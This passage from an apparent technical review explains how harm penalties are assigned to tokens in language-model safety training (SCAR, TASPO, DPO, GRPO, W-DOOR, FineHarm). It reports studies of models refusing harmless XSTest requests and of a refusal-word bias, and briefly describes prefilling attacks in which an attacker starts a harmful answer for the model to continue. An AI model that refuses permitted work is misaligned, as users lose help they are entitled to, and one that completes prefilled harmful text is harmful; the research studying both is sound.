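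Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini preferred the result to ordinary training in 53 per cent of comparisons and the reverse in 37, and the margin over SCAR was 48 to 43. They then tried the trained models on prompts from four safety datasets, using a larger reward model as the judge:

| Prompts | Against ordinary training: wins and losses | Against SCAR: wins and losses |
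|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 48.4 to 45.4 | 51.6 to 44.4 |
| AdvBench | 52.5 to 43.4 | 44.4 to 49.6 |
| ToxiGen | 46.6 to 43.4 | 47.7 to 47.5 |
| SafeRLHF | 53.5 to 45.3 | 50.1 to 45.9 |

The method beat ordinary training on all four but lost to SCAR on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. These results are a reward model's preferences between pairs of responses, so they don't measure how many responses were harmful.

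The stronger evidence for starting with sentences is that training was more stable. In one run with a high learning rate, the training reward for SCAR and attention-based credit fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while the reward for S2T-RLHF remained fairly steady. Each training step took 21.2 seconds with S2T-RLHF, 27.0 with SCAR and 11.7 with ordinary training.

### Letting the outcome fix the total

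Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, reweight blame in a similar way for models that carry out tasks over many steps. Their method, TASPO, starts from the GRPO advantage $A_i$ of a complete attempt $i$ and multiplies it by a weight for each of its $T_i$ steps:

$$\tilde A_{it} = A_i\,w_{it}, \qquad 1-\epsilon \le w_{it} \le 1+\epsilon, \qquad \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t w_{it} = 1$$

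Because $\epsilon$ is less than 1, every weight is positive. The outcome therefore determines whether the steps receive credit or blame, and how much in total. Information about the process only shifts some of that total between steps.

That information comes from successful attempts at the same task. Another language model extracts advice from them, such as which action must come first, and keeps only what applies to the attempt in question. The program then measures how much more likely each action becomes when the model can read the advice. It compares each action's increase with the average for the attempt and obtains a support score $\hat d_{it}$. The weights are

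$$w_{it} = 1 + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(q_{it} - \bar q_i), \qquad q_{it} = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\mathrm{sign}(A_i)\,\hat d_{it}}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $\tau$ sets the sensitivity and $\bar q_i$ is the average of $q_{it}$ over the attempt. The sign of $A_i$ matters because a larger weight means more blame in a failed attempt. With it, an action that the advice supports gets more credit in a success and less blame in a failure.

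Suppose the A-B-C response has an advantage of −1, and another attempt stopped harmlessly after A and B. Advice from that attempt might make A and B more likely and C less likely, giving $\hat d/\tau$ values of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the segments receive −0.90, −0.90 and −1.20. This correctly shifts blame from A and B to C, but the limits on the weights prevent the method from ever reducing the blame on A and B to zero.

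With Qwen2.5-3B, TASPO raised the success rate on simulated household tasks from 74.2 to 86.3 per cent and on simulated shopping from 63.3 to 78.1 per cent. Training the model only to imitate its own advice-guided behaviour, without using the outcome, gave success rates of 28.1 and 3.1 per cent. On the household tasks, weighting whole actions did better than weighting single tokens by 6.6 percentage points. Yang and colleagues did not test the method on safety data. If no attempt succeeds, TASPO has no advice to extract and reverts to plain GRPO, so it would not help a model that always responds harmfully to a prompt.

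### What the model would have written next

Prefix differences and Shapley values depend on the response and the judge, while advantages also depend on the model that wrote the response. Suppose the model writes A with probability 0.5, B after A with probability 0.4, and C after both with probability 0.9. Before it writes anything, the chance of harm is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

| Text so far | Chance of harm | Prefix value | Advantage of the latest segment |
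|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.18 | −0.18 | – |
| A | 0.36 | −0.36 | −0.18 |
| A, B | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| A, B, C | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.10 |

B receives most of the blame because the model nearly always writes C after A and B. C completes the harm but adds little to a risk that was already 90 per cent. Stopping after B would have had an advantage of +0.90, because it avoids the whole penalty and the model rarely does it.

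Now suppose the model writes C after A and B only 10 per cent of the time. The prefix values become −0.02, −0.04, −0.10 and −1, so A, B and C receive −0.02, −0.06 and −0.90. The response is the same, but nearly all the blame has moved from the opening to the last segment. This shift can also happen within one training run, because the penalty on B shrinks as the model learns to stop before C.

| Rule | A | B | C |
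|---|---|---|---|
| Full return on each segment | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Prefix differences | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley values | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Owen values, A grouped with B | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| S2T-RLHF, equal influence: sentence shares | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| S2T-RLHF, equal influence: penalty on each token | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| TASPO, with the support scores above | −0.90 | −0.90 | −1.20 |
| Advantages, C likely | −0.18 | −0.54 | −0.10 |
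| Advantages, C unlikely | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.90 |

Prefix differences locate the point where the text becomes harmful, and Shapley values measure how much the harm depends on each segment. Advantages measure how much each choice raised the risk for this model, so they are better suited to steering the model than to marking bad text.

### Why the best model can stay the same

Many of these divisions are safe to train on even though they disagree so much, and a theorem much older than language models explains why. Researchers often give a learning program extra rewards for progress, and the program may then learn to collect those rewards instead of reaching the goal. For example, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in a loop, collecting its progress reward again and again.

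Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an extra reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged if it is a difference in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after an action, $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to a situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. With $\gamma = 1$, a cyclist who returns to the starting point gains no extra reward overall, because the differences around a loop add up to zero. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the task, extra rewards of any other form may change the best behaviour.

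A bonus for every harmless sentence would encourage padding, much as a badly designed bonus can encourage loops in tasks where earlier states can be revisited. A response never returns to an earlier prefix, so loops can't occur here. RED avoids rewarding padding. Let $\Phi$ be the reward model's score for each unfinished prefix and 0 for the finished response. If the whole score is originally given at the end, adding the differences in $\Phi$ between successive prefixes gives RED's token rewards. This changes the total for every response to the prompt by the same amount, $-R(x,\varnothing)$, so the ranking stays the same.

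For text without a discount, the condition is that each token's reward must depend only on the prompt and the text up to that token, and the total must differ from the original score by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Placing −1 on C satisfies this, as does the equal division from the previous section, in which the end marker's reward cancels the earlier penalties if the response is harmless.

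What placement changes is the learning. PPO does not apply a token's reward to that token alone. Wu and colleagues give the usual formula, in which each token also receives a share of what comes later:

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\big[r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)\big]$$

$V$ is the learned estimate of the prefix value, and $\lambda$ here controls how strongly later rewards affect earlier tokens. Early in training $V$ may be useless, say 0 everywhere. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 places before the end marker then receives $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 per cent, of a penalty on that marker. If the penalty is only 10 places after the token, the token receives 60 per cent of it. Moving the penalty closer to the fault can therefore speed up learning a great deal.

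Once $V$ is exact, the way the reward is divided among the tokens no longer affects their advantages. An exact estimate accounts for the rewards already given, so it becomes $V - \Phi$, and the potentials cancel. In the first A-B-C example, if C carries the −1, its advantage is −1 + 0 − (−0.90) = −0.10. If the end marker carries the −1, the advantage of C is 0 + (−1) − (−0.90) = −0.10. RED's division of 0, 0 and −1 thus ends up as the −0.18, −0.54 and −0.10 of the advantage rule, so A and B still receive blame. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for simpler learners, that shaping rewards produce the same updates as starting the learner with different estimates.

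### When the guarantee lapses

Shapley values do not quite meet the condition, because the reward for an early segment depends on later ones. A receives −1/3 if the response continues with B and C, but 0 if it stops after B. Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR preserves the best model, and the totals do match for every complete response. But PPO credits a token only with rewards that come after the choice. The −2/3 assigned to A and B comes before the model chooses C, so it does not affect the update for C. With an exact estimate of later rewards, the advantage of C shrinks from −0.10 to −0.03.

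When goals conflict, a token's Shapley value can even have the wrong sign. Suppose C is also useful and adds 0.5 to the score whenever it appears. The A-B-C response then scores −0.5, which is worse than the 0 for stopping after B. But the Shapley value of C is 0.5 − 1/3, or about +0.17. If training credits each token only with the rewards from that token onward, the model will therefore learn to write C after A and B, although this lowers the total score. Prefix differences give C the correct value of −0.5.

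The theorem also doesn't cover methods that discard or rescale part of the reward. In *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) train only on segments whose reward has the same sign as the score of the whole response, to protect correct passages in rejected responses, such as an accurately quoted proverb. This spares some harmless text, and the trained models' win rate was about 10 percentage points higher on a mixture of helpfulness and mathematics data. But the remaining rewards no longer add up to the original score. The weights in S2T-RLHF and TASPO multiply advantages instead of adding potential differences, so the theorem doesn't apply to them either. Yang and colleagues guarantee only that the sign and average of the advantage stay the same, and note that the direction of the update can still change.

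A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 causes a subtler problem, because RED subtracts one score from the next without including $\gamma$. If the score falls by 1 when the reply recommends butter for a burn, and recovers by 1 when it withdraws the advice a hundred tokens later, the two changes should cancel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the recovery offsets only 0.37 of the fall, so training discourages the model from quoting a falsehood even to correct it. Developers usually set $\gamma$ to 1 for language models, which removes the problem.

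Even where the theorem applies, it concerns the best possible model rather than the one that training reaches. It also can't correct errors in the reward model. If the reward model's score doesn't reflect a dangerous combination, no faithful division of that score will reflect it either.

### Scoring fragments and texts with holes

All these methods use a reward model beyond what it was trained to do. Developers usually train reward models by comparing complete responses, but RED needs scores for text that stops mid-sentence. A low score for "Take the cold drink and" might mean that the advice is dangerous, that it resembles the start of dangerous advice, or that it is unfinished. If the score drops by 0.5 there and recovers when the sentence ends, one harmless token receives −0.5 and another +0.5. These errors cancel in the total and leave the best model unchanged, but they add noise to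 every update. In *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, the variance of token rewards was often 10 to 100 times that of whole-response rewards. The same problem arises when STAR applies guard models to partial responses.

The blame also depends on what a fragment's score means. If the reward model gives A-B a score of −0.6 because such openings often end badly, the prefix differences become 0, −0.6 and −0.4. These resemble advantages, but they reflect how responses continue in the reward model's training data rather than how the model being trained would continue them.

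Shapley values require scoring texts that nobody would write. To score A and C without B, SCAR replaces B with blank spaces, and a reward model may react to the gap as well as to the missing content. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes meaningful scores for partial text, and that programs checking only final answers cannot provide such scores. Chen and colleagues avoid large gaps by deleting one word at a time. Their edited responses look more natural, but three deletions in a long sentence can easily miss the word that matters.

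Even a perfect judge of fragments would not determine how to split the score among tokens. In the Tarn response, four true sentences falsely suggest fraud. Suppose a judge gives a version −1 if it mentions the fault together with the fundraising or the share sale without giving the dates, and 0 otherwise.

| Sentence | Prefix differences | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers found the fault | 0 | −2/3 |
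| Tarn raised money | −1 | −1/6 |
| The founder sold shares | 0 | −1/6 |
| Tarn withdrew the monitor | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values assign most of the blame to the sentence reporting the fault, because the false impression cannot arise without it. Yet a patient with the monitor probably needs to read that sentence most. Prefix differences blame the fundraising sentence only because it comes second. Both rules do reward the model for supplying the missing date. If the response ends with the fifth sentence, which gives the dates, that sentence receives +1 from prefix differences and 5/12 from Shapley values.

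## Penalties that fall on harmless tokens in DPO and GRPO

Dividing a score among tokens requires a reward model that can score fragments of a response. Two widely used training methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) and GRPO, avoid this by comparing complete responses to the same prompt. DPO compares a preferred response with a rejected one, and GRPO compares each response's score with the average for its group. The comparison protects some harmless tokens, even though neither method identifies the harmful ones, because good and bad responses push the probabilities of the tokens they share in opposite directions. How many harmless tokens it protects depends on which responses are compared.

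### What cancels in a preference pair

DPO has no separate reward model, but, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, explain, it implicitly gives every token a reward. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, the reward of token $y_t$ after the prefix $s_t$ is

$$r_t = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

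The reward is positive if training has made the token more likely and negative if it has made the token less likely, and $\beta$ sets the scale. With $+$ for the preferred response and $-$ for the rejected one, DPO reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t^{+} - \sum_t r_t^{-}\Big)$$

Each update therefore moves the model in the direction

$$\beta g\,\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t^{+} \mid s_t^{+}) - \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t^{-} \mid s_t^{-})\Big], \qquad g = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t^{-} - \sum_t r_t^{+}\Big)$$

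All rewards are 0 at the start of training, so $g$ is 1/2. It shrinks towards 0 as the model learns to separate the two responses.

If both responses begin with the same ten tokens, the first ten terms of each sum have the same prompt, prefix and token, so their gradients are equal and cancel exactly when subtracted. After the first differing token, the prefixes are different, so later terms have no exact counterpart, even where the two responses use the same words again.

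The table shows how much this matters for the A-B-C response, in which three cold remedies together exceed the safe dose of acetaminophen. It gives the coefficient on each segment of this rejected response at the start of training, with $\beta = 0.1$, for three possible preferred responses.

| Preferred response | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, end | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| A, end | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
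| A refusal with a different first word | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the preferred response stops before C, DPO puts all the blame on C, as prefix differences do. When the preferred response is a refusal, DPO spreads the penalty over every token, as the basic policy-gradient update does. The harmful response is the same in each row, so the choice of preferred response determines how the blame is distributed.

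Suppose both responses end with "Ask a pharmacist if you are unsure", which follows A and B in the preferred response and all three segments in the rejected one. The update makes this advice more likely after two products and less likely after three, when the reader needs it most. The model computes both probabilities with the same parameters, so the two effects will partly offset each other, but we can't tell from the formula by how much.

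Zhou and colleagues try to correct the implicit rewards with explicit ones. A language model estimates how likely each token would be in a better version of the answer and in a worse version, and a program converts the ratio into a score $\hat r_t$ between −0.5 and 0.5. If $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, a token in the rejected response has the coefficient

$$\beta g\,(\alpha \hat r_t - 1)$$

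Even a token with the best possible score is penalized unless $\alpha$ is greater than 2. A harmless sentence that would suit either version scores about 0, and its penalty isn't reduced. The method beat DPO by up to 3.8 and 4.4 percentage points on two instruction-following tests, neither of which measures harm.

### What cancels in a group of responses

GRPO can cancel more, because it compares more responses. In a group of one harmful response and three harmless ones, as in the earlier example, every token of the harmful response receives −0.75 and every token of the others +0.25. If several responses share a prefix, its tokens receive the sum:

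| Responses that contain the prefix | Total |
|---|---|
| The harmful one only | −0.75 |
| The harmful one and one harmless one | −0.50 |
| The harmful one and two harmless ones | −0.25 |
| All four | 0 |

Suppose $k$ responses share a prefix, their average score is $m$, and the average of the whole group is $M$. Their advantages on that prefix then add up to $k(m - M)$. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that GRPO is equivalent to a method that scores each shared prefix by the average result of the responses containing it. GRPO therefore provides a crude form of process supervision, even though each response gets only one score.

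The proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight for every token, but the original version of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. If the harmful response has 100 tokens and the three harmless ones have 400 each, every token in an opening shared by all four receives −0.0075 from the harmful response and +0.0019 from the harmless ones combined, a total of about −0.0056. Training therefore slightly lowers the opening's probability, even though the opening can't be used to tell which responses are harmful.

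Shared prefixes are common in practice. Sullivan and Koller trained a small reasoning model on mathematics in groups of six, and only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap. With groups of 36, all 1,100 had some. But two responses count as overlapping if they share only their first token, and anything after they diverge gets no protection. (Classifiers with one label per exchange have a related problem with shared prefixes, which Constitutional Classifiers++ has to deal with.)

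### Why rare openings are the most exposed

A single group has too few responses to show whether an opening is risky. Let $h$ be the model's overall chance of a harmful response and $h_s$ its chance when the response begins with opening $s$. Over many groups, the average number the opening receives each time it appears approaches its advantage, $h - h_s$.

The average takes time to settle, though. If $h$ is 0.25, the average will typically be off by about $0.43/\sqrt{k}$ after the opening has appeared $k$ times, which is 0.43 after one appearance and 0.04 after a hundred. A model that uses the opening half the time needs about 200 responses to write it a hundred times, and one that uses it once in a hundred responses needs about 10,000.

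In a group of four, such a rare opening will almost always appear in only one response. If that response turns out harmful, the opening takes the full −0.75, with no harmless response to offset it. The penalty also has a larger effect on a rare token, because it lowers the written token's logit in proportion to one minus the token's probability. With a step size of 1, a penalty of −0.75 lowers the logit by 0.74 if the token's probability was 0.01, but by only 0.0075 if it was 0.99. The opening then becomes even rarer, which leaves fewer chances for a harmless continuation to raise its probability again.

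GRPO usually also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which increases the penalty for a rare failure. In the group of four, each token in the harmful response receives −1.73. If one response in 64 is harmful, each of its tokens receives −7.94, while each token in the harmless responses receives +0.13. In a larger group, the penalty on a common opening is more likely to be canceled by harmless responses that share it, but a harmless phrase that appears only in the harmful response gets a much larger penalty.

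Sullivan and Koller show that training can also penalize the opening of the best response. In their example, three of six responses begin with the same three tokens and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The three responses that share the opening average 0.33 and the whole group averages 0.42, so training makes the opening less likely.

In a test of how far this can go, GPT-2 had to choose left or right four times. One path scored 1. In one version, all other paths with the same first move scored −1, and every path with the opposite first move scored 0.7. Models sometimes took the best path early in training, but none of the five trained with GRPO took it in the last 50 steps. The first move really did have a low expected score for a model that usually went wrong afterwards, so this was not a sampling error. A safety-trained model could fail in the same way if the best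 answer to a medical question begins with the same explanation as most of the dangerous ones.

Their remedy divides each token's update by the number of responses that share the prefix. In the test above, models trained this way took the best path 75 per cent of the time. On five sets of mathematics problems, the change raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 48.4 to 55.8 per cent in one setting and from 53.9 to 57.4 per cent in another. Results for a small Llama model were mixed. However, the remedy never changes a penalty's sign. In the group of four, it reduces a penalty of −0.50 to −0.25, but an opening that appears only in the harmful response still receives the full −0.75.

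### Refusal training that made refusals rarer

Penalising harmless text can also make the preferred response less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so the loss can fall while both lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and studies where the lost probability goes.

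The simplest experiment trained each model on one prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely.

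The explanation lies in how a model calculates its logits. The logit of each possible next token $z$ is the product $W_z \cdot h$, where $h$ is a list of numbers representing the text so far and $W_z$ is a list representing $z$. Training on the pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, including their negative meaning.

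For example, let "No" be (3, 1), "Never" (3, −1) and "Yes" (−3, 2), where the first number represents negation. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), which contains no negation. If $h$ starts at (0.5, 0.2), the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" are 0.58, 0.39 and 0.04. Moving $h$ by (0, 2) twice changes them to 0.23, 0.00 and 0.77. The model now strongly prefers "No" to "Never", as the training pair required, but it usually answers "Yes".

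Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge preferred refusals to answers. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rate fell similarly on new prompts.

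In most of these pairs, the rejected response was harmless. When both responses were refusals, any opening words they shared cancelled out, but if one began "I cannot" and the other "I'm sorry", training penalised a good refusal. Refusal rates fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of answers.

Pal and colleagues, who proposed a modified DPO in a 2024 paper called *Smaug*, had suggested that preferred responses lose probability when the two texts differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues tested this on subsets of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset. The number of edits did not predict the loss, but similarity inside the model did. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal lists over the tokens of the two responses, their measure is

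$$H^{+} \cdot H^{-} - H^{+} \cdot H^{+}$$

The higher this score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. Two long refusals can share few words and still have similar representations inside the model, so counting the edits between them would miss the similarity.

Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but keeping more made refusals rarer again. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less. Filtering therefore works but discards most of the data, including any harmless wording those pairs could have taught.

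### Correct steps inside wrong answers

In GRPO, penalizing wrong solutions can also lower the probability of correct ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each mathematics problem and kept the problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions. For each problem, they restarted from the same model, applied one GRPO update and measured the change in the probability of the correct solutions. That probability barely rose on some problems and fell on others. Removing the penalties on wrong solutions usually produced much larger gains.

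Gains tended to be smallest where the wrong solutions were nearly right. One problem is to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong solution lists the primes correctly, but leaves 29 out of its list of odd numbers and answers 8 instead of 9. Most of its text is correct, but GRPO penalizes the accurate list of primes as much as the omission. Little of this penalty cancels exactly, because the correct and incorrect solutions soon differ in wording.

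Their remedy looks for tokens in wrong solutions whose penalties would hurt the correct ones. For the token at position $j$ of a wrong solution, it computes

$$s_j = \sum_i \sum_k a_{ikj}\,\big(h^{+}_{ik} \cdot h^{-}_{j}\big)$$

The sum covers every position $k$ in every correct solution $i$. The product measures how similar the model's internal states are at the two positions, and $a_{ikj}$ measures how similar its prediction errors are. If $s_j$ exceeds a threshold based on how strongly the correct solutions affect one another, the program reduces or removes the token's penalty. In the example with primes, the selected words included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". Reducing or removing the penalties on the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less.

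Across four Qwen models trained on the same problems, the remedy raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. The largest gain is less reliable than it looks because it came from one more correct answer on a set of 30 problems and five more on a set of 40, while accuracy fell on two of the three larger sets. The remedy's effect on the probability of correct solutions is clearer than its effect on test scores.

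The damage is greater when a model searches the web before answering. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that by training step 140, about 60 per cent of wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as the first search in a correct response. Two such searches may be worded differently, so the reward for one need not cancel the penalty on the other. The probability of the first search fell faster than that of the next action, and the model eventually began to write nonsense. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four models tested.

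Their remedy keeps the penalties on wrong responses but protects correct ones. If an update makes a whole action in a correct response less likely, an extra loss resists the drop at the tokens responsible. This prevented the collapse and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score to 48.0 per cent, from GRPO's best of 35.0 per cent before it collapsed. The method doesn't have to identify which parts of a wrong response were wrong, which would be an advantage when harm has no single location.

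### Why negative examples are still useful

When Deng, Ren and colleagues trained a mathematics model only on good responses, average accuracy fell from 41.1 to 39.8 per cent. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, instead trained a model only by penalising its wrong solutions. The table shows the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

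| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 |

Training with penalties alone did almost as well as GRPO on the first attempt, and it preserved the variety of the model's responses. Zhu and colleagues explain this with the same formula that shows why rare openings are vulnerable. When the model is nearly certain of a token, as with ordinary grammar, the penalty hardly changes that token's probability. When the model is less certain, the penalty moves probability to the other candidates in proportion to how likely they already were. The penalties for an error stop once the model no longer makes it.

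The method therefore relies on the model's next most likely response being better than its most likely one. That was often true of these mathematics problems, since even the untrained model solved nearly all of them within 256 attempts. In the refusal experiment, the rejected response was usually a refusal, and the alternatives included complying with the request. Penalties on whole responses can evidently work well when the rejected responses are bad and the model can already produce better ones. It would be unwise to expect the same result when both responses in a pair are good refusals, or when none of the model's likely responses is safe.

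Wrong responses also contain much that is worth learning. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model improved substantially after training to imitate 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers, although it scored 5 to 10 per cent lower than one trained on correct solutions. The wrong solutions often included useful steps, such as checking earlier work and trying another approach. Penalizing every token equally would discourage these steps along with the mistakes.

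The most useful negative examples seem to contain the most text worth keeping. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions influenced training more than other wrong answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. For harm, the equivalent would be a response that is sound apart from one dangerous addition. Comparing it with an unrelated refusal penalises all the sound text, whereas a version that stops before the addition shows the model where the two responses differ.

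### Refusal words that become likely everywhere

Over thousands of preference pairs, safety training can also teach a model to begin with an apology regardless of the question. In a typical safety pair, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. Their first words differ, so the training updates to those words don't cancel. Training raises the probability of "Sorry" and lowers that of the harmful answer's opening, which may be as ordinary as "Here are some".

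Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, measured this preference with prompts that meant nothing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, first for helpfulness and then for safety, and gave it 500 strings of random tokens. At each of the first 20 positions of the response, they calculated the average change in every token's logit caused by the safety training:

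$$b_i = \text{average of } \big[f_{\text{safe}}(\text{text before position } i) - f_{\text{before}}(\text{text before position } i)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the list of logits for the next token. A random string contains nothing to refuse, yet the logits of words that begin refusals had risen much more than those of most other words. The effect grew when the researchers let the model move further from its starting point.

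Their correction requires no further training. While the model writes its first 20 tokens, a program subtracts $b_i$ from the logits at position $i$. Suppose that after a harmless question "Sorry" has a logit of 5 and "To" has 4, and that safety training added 2 to "Sorry" on random prompts and nothing to "To". If the model chooses between these two words, subtracting 2 lowers the chance of "Sorry" from 73 to 27 per cent. If "Sorry" has a logit of 9 after a dangerous request and "To" still has 4, the same subtraction lowers the chance only from 99 to 95 per cent. The correction removes the part of the preference for "Sorry" that doesn't depend on the question and keeps the rest.

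With GPT-4 as judge, the corrected model's win rate against the original model rose from 0.59 to 0.67, and its safety scores remained high. But some answers were still unhelpful without the apology, so the bias extends beyond the opening words. Copying negative openings from the training data does not fully explain the bias, because a similar one appeared after Tran and colleagues removed nearly 2,000 examples that began with negative phrases. One possible reason is that the remaining pairs still penalised the openings of harmful answers, and any probability those openings lost had to go to other words, including apologies.

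### Does W-DOOR locate harm or refusal style?

Words in the prompt can also trigger unnecessary refusals. The XSTest benchmark includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) used it to check whether stronger safety training made models refuse harmless requests more often.

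Their method, DOOR, appends the first few tokens of a harmful answer to a harmful request and trains the model to refuse from there. A second term makes the complete harmful answer less likely. W-DOOR adds a weight to each token of the refusal:

$$\beta_t = \Big(\frac{\pi^{*}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\Big)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $s_t$ is again the prefix, and $\pi^*$ is a safer model, which in practice can be one trained with DPO. The experiments used $\tau = 5$. If the safer model is 32 times as likely as the other model to write "cannot" at some point, the word gets a weight of 2. A word that is equally likely under both models gets a weight of 1.

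The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

| Training | Successful prefilling attacks (%) | Refusals on XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 40.9 |
| Imitating refusals | 7.1 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 44.0 |

DPO gave worse protection than DOOR and caused more unnecessary refusals. The difference between the last two rows is the effect of the token weights. The weights prevented some further attacks but raised refusals on XSTest by 3.3 percentage points. The same increase occurred with a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, where DOOR had already reduced successful prefilling attacks to about 1 per cent.

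Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harmful answers may partly cause the extra refusals. The program cuts each answer at a random point, so some of the fragments are harmless, and the model learns to switch from harmless text to a refusal. This can't fully explain the increase, because DOOR uses the same fragments and refused no more often than the original model. The fragments may matter more once the weights strengthen the switch. Longer training reduced both successful attacks and unnecessary refusals, so the extra refusals may not be permanent.

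W-DOOR's weights show which words distinguish a refusal from what the original model would have written. After a harmful fragment, they emphasised words such as "cannot". Without the fragments, most of the weight fell on words with no clear connection to safety. The weights apply only to the refusal, so they don't distinguish between tokens in the harmful answer. In the A-B-C response, W-DOOR would strengthen the words that interrupt the list of remedies, but it would not identify the third remedy as the one that makes the dose dangerous. A version of DPO weighted by harmfulness scores, as in the work on FineHarm, is meant to direct the penalty at the harmful tokens.

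## FineHarm and Qwen3Guard: labelling the tokens of harmful responses

To penalize the harmful tokens of a response, a developer first has to identify them. Paying people to mark them, as the toxic-spans competition did, is slow, and raters often disagree. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 language-model responses in which software labels the tokens. They trained a streaming classifier on it and used the classifier's scores to weight the penalties in DPO. FineHarm's labels depend on word classes, such as noun and verb. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models released the same year, takes its labels from samples of how a response might continue. This method is better suited to harm that arises from a combination of tokens.

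### From verdicts on responses to labels on words

Li and colleagues began with 14,064 harmful and 29,564 benign responses. Most came from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset. They generated the remaining 5,700 or so, all harmful, with a version of Llama that lacks the usual safety training, and used a vote among three moderation tools to label responses as harmful or benign.

A language model then splits each response into sentences and marks each sentence as harmful or harmless. A filter discards responses whose sentence labels conflict with the verdict on the whole. Finally, a program finds the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences. If $u_{s(t)}$ is 1 when the sentence containing word $t$ is harmful, and $n_t$ is 1 when the word belongs to one of those classes, the word's label is

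$$z_t = u_{s(t)}\, n_t$$

In the harmful responses, about 46 per cent of the sentences and about 33 per cent of the words are labelled harmful. If harmful sentences are roughly as long as the others, the rule marks about 70 per cent of the words in the harmful ones. One response in the dataset answers three innocent requests and one for help with breaking into an email account. In the instruction to find the victim's email address, the rule marks "find", "victim", "email" and "address". These words are in the right part of the response, but "email" is hardly more harmful than "the", which the rule leaves unmarked.

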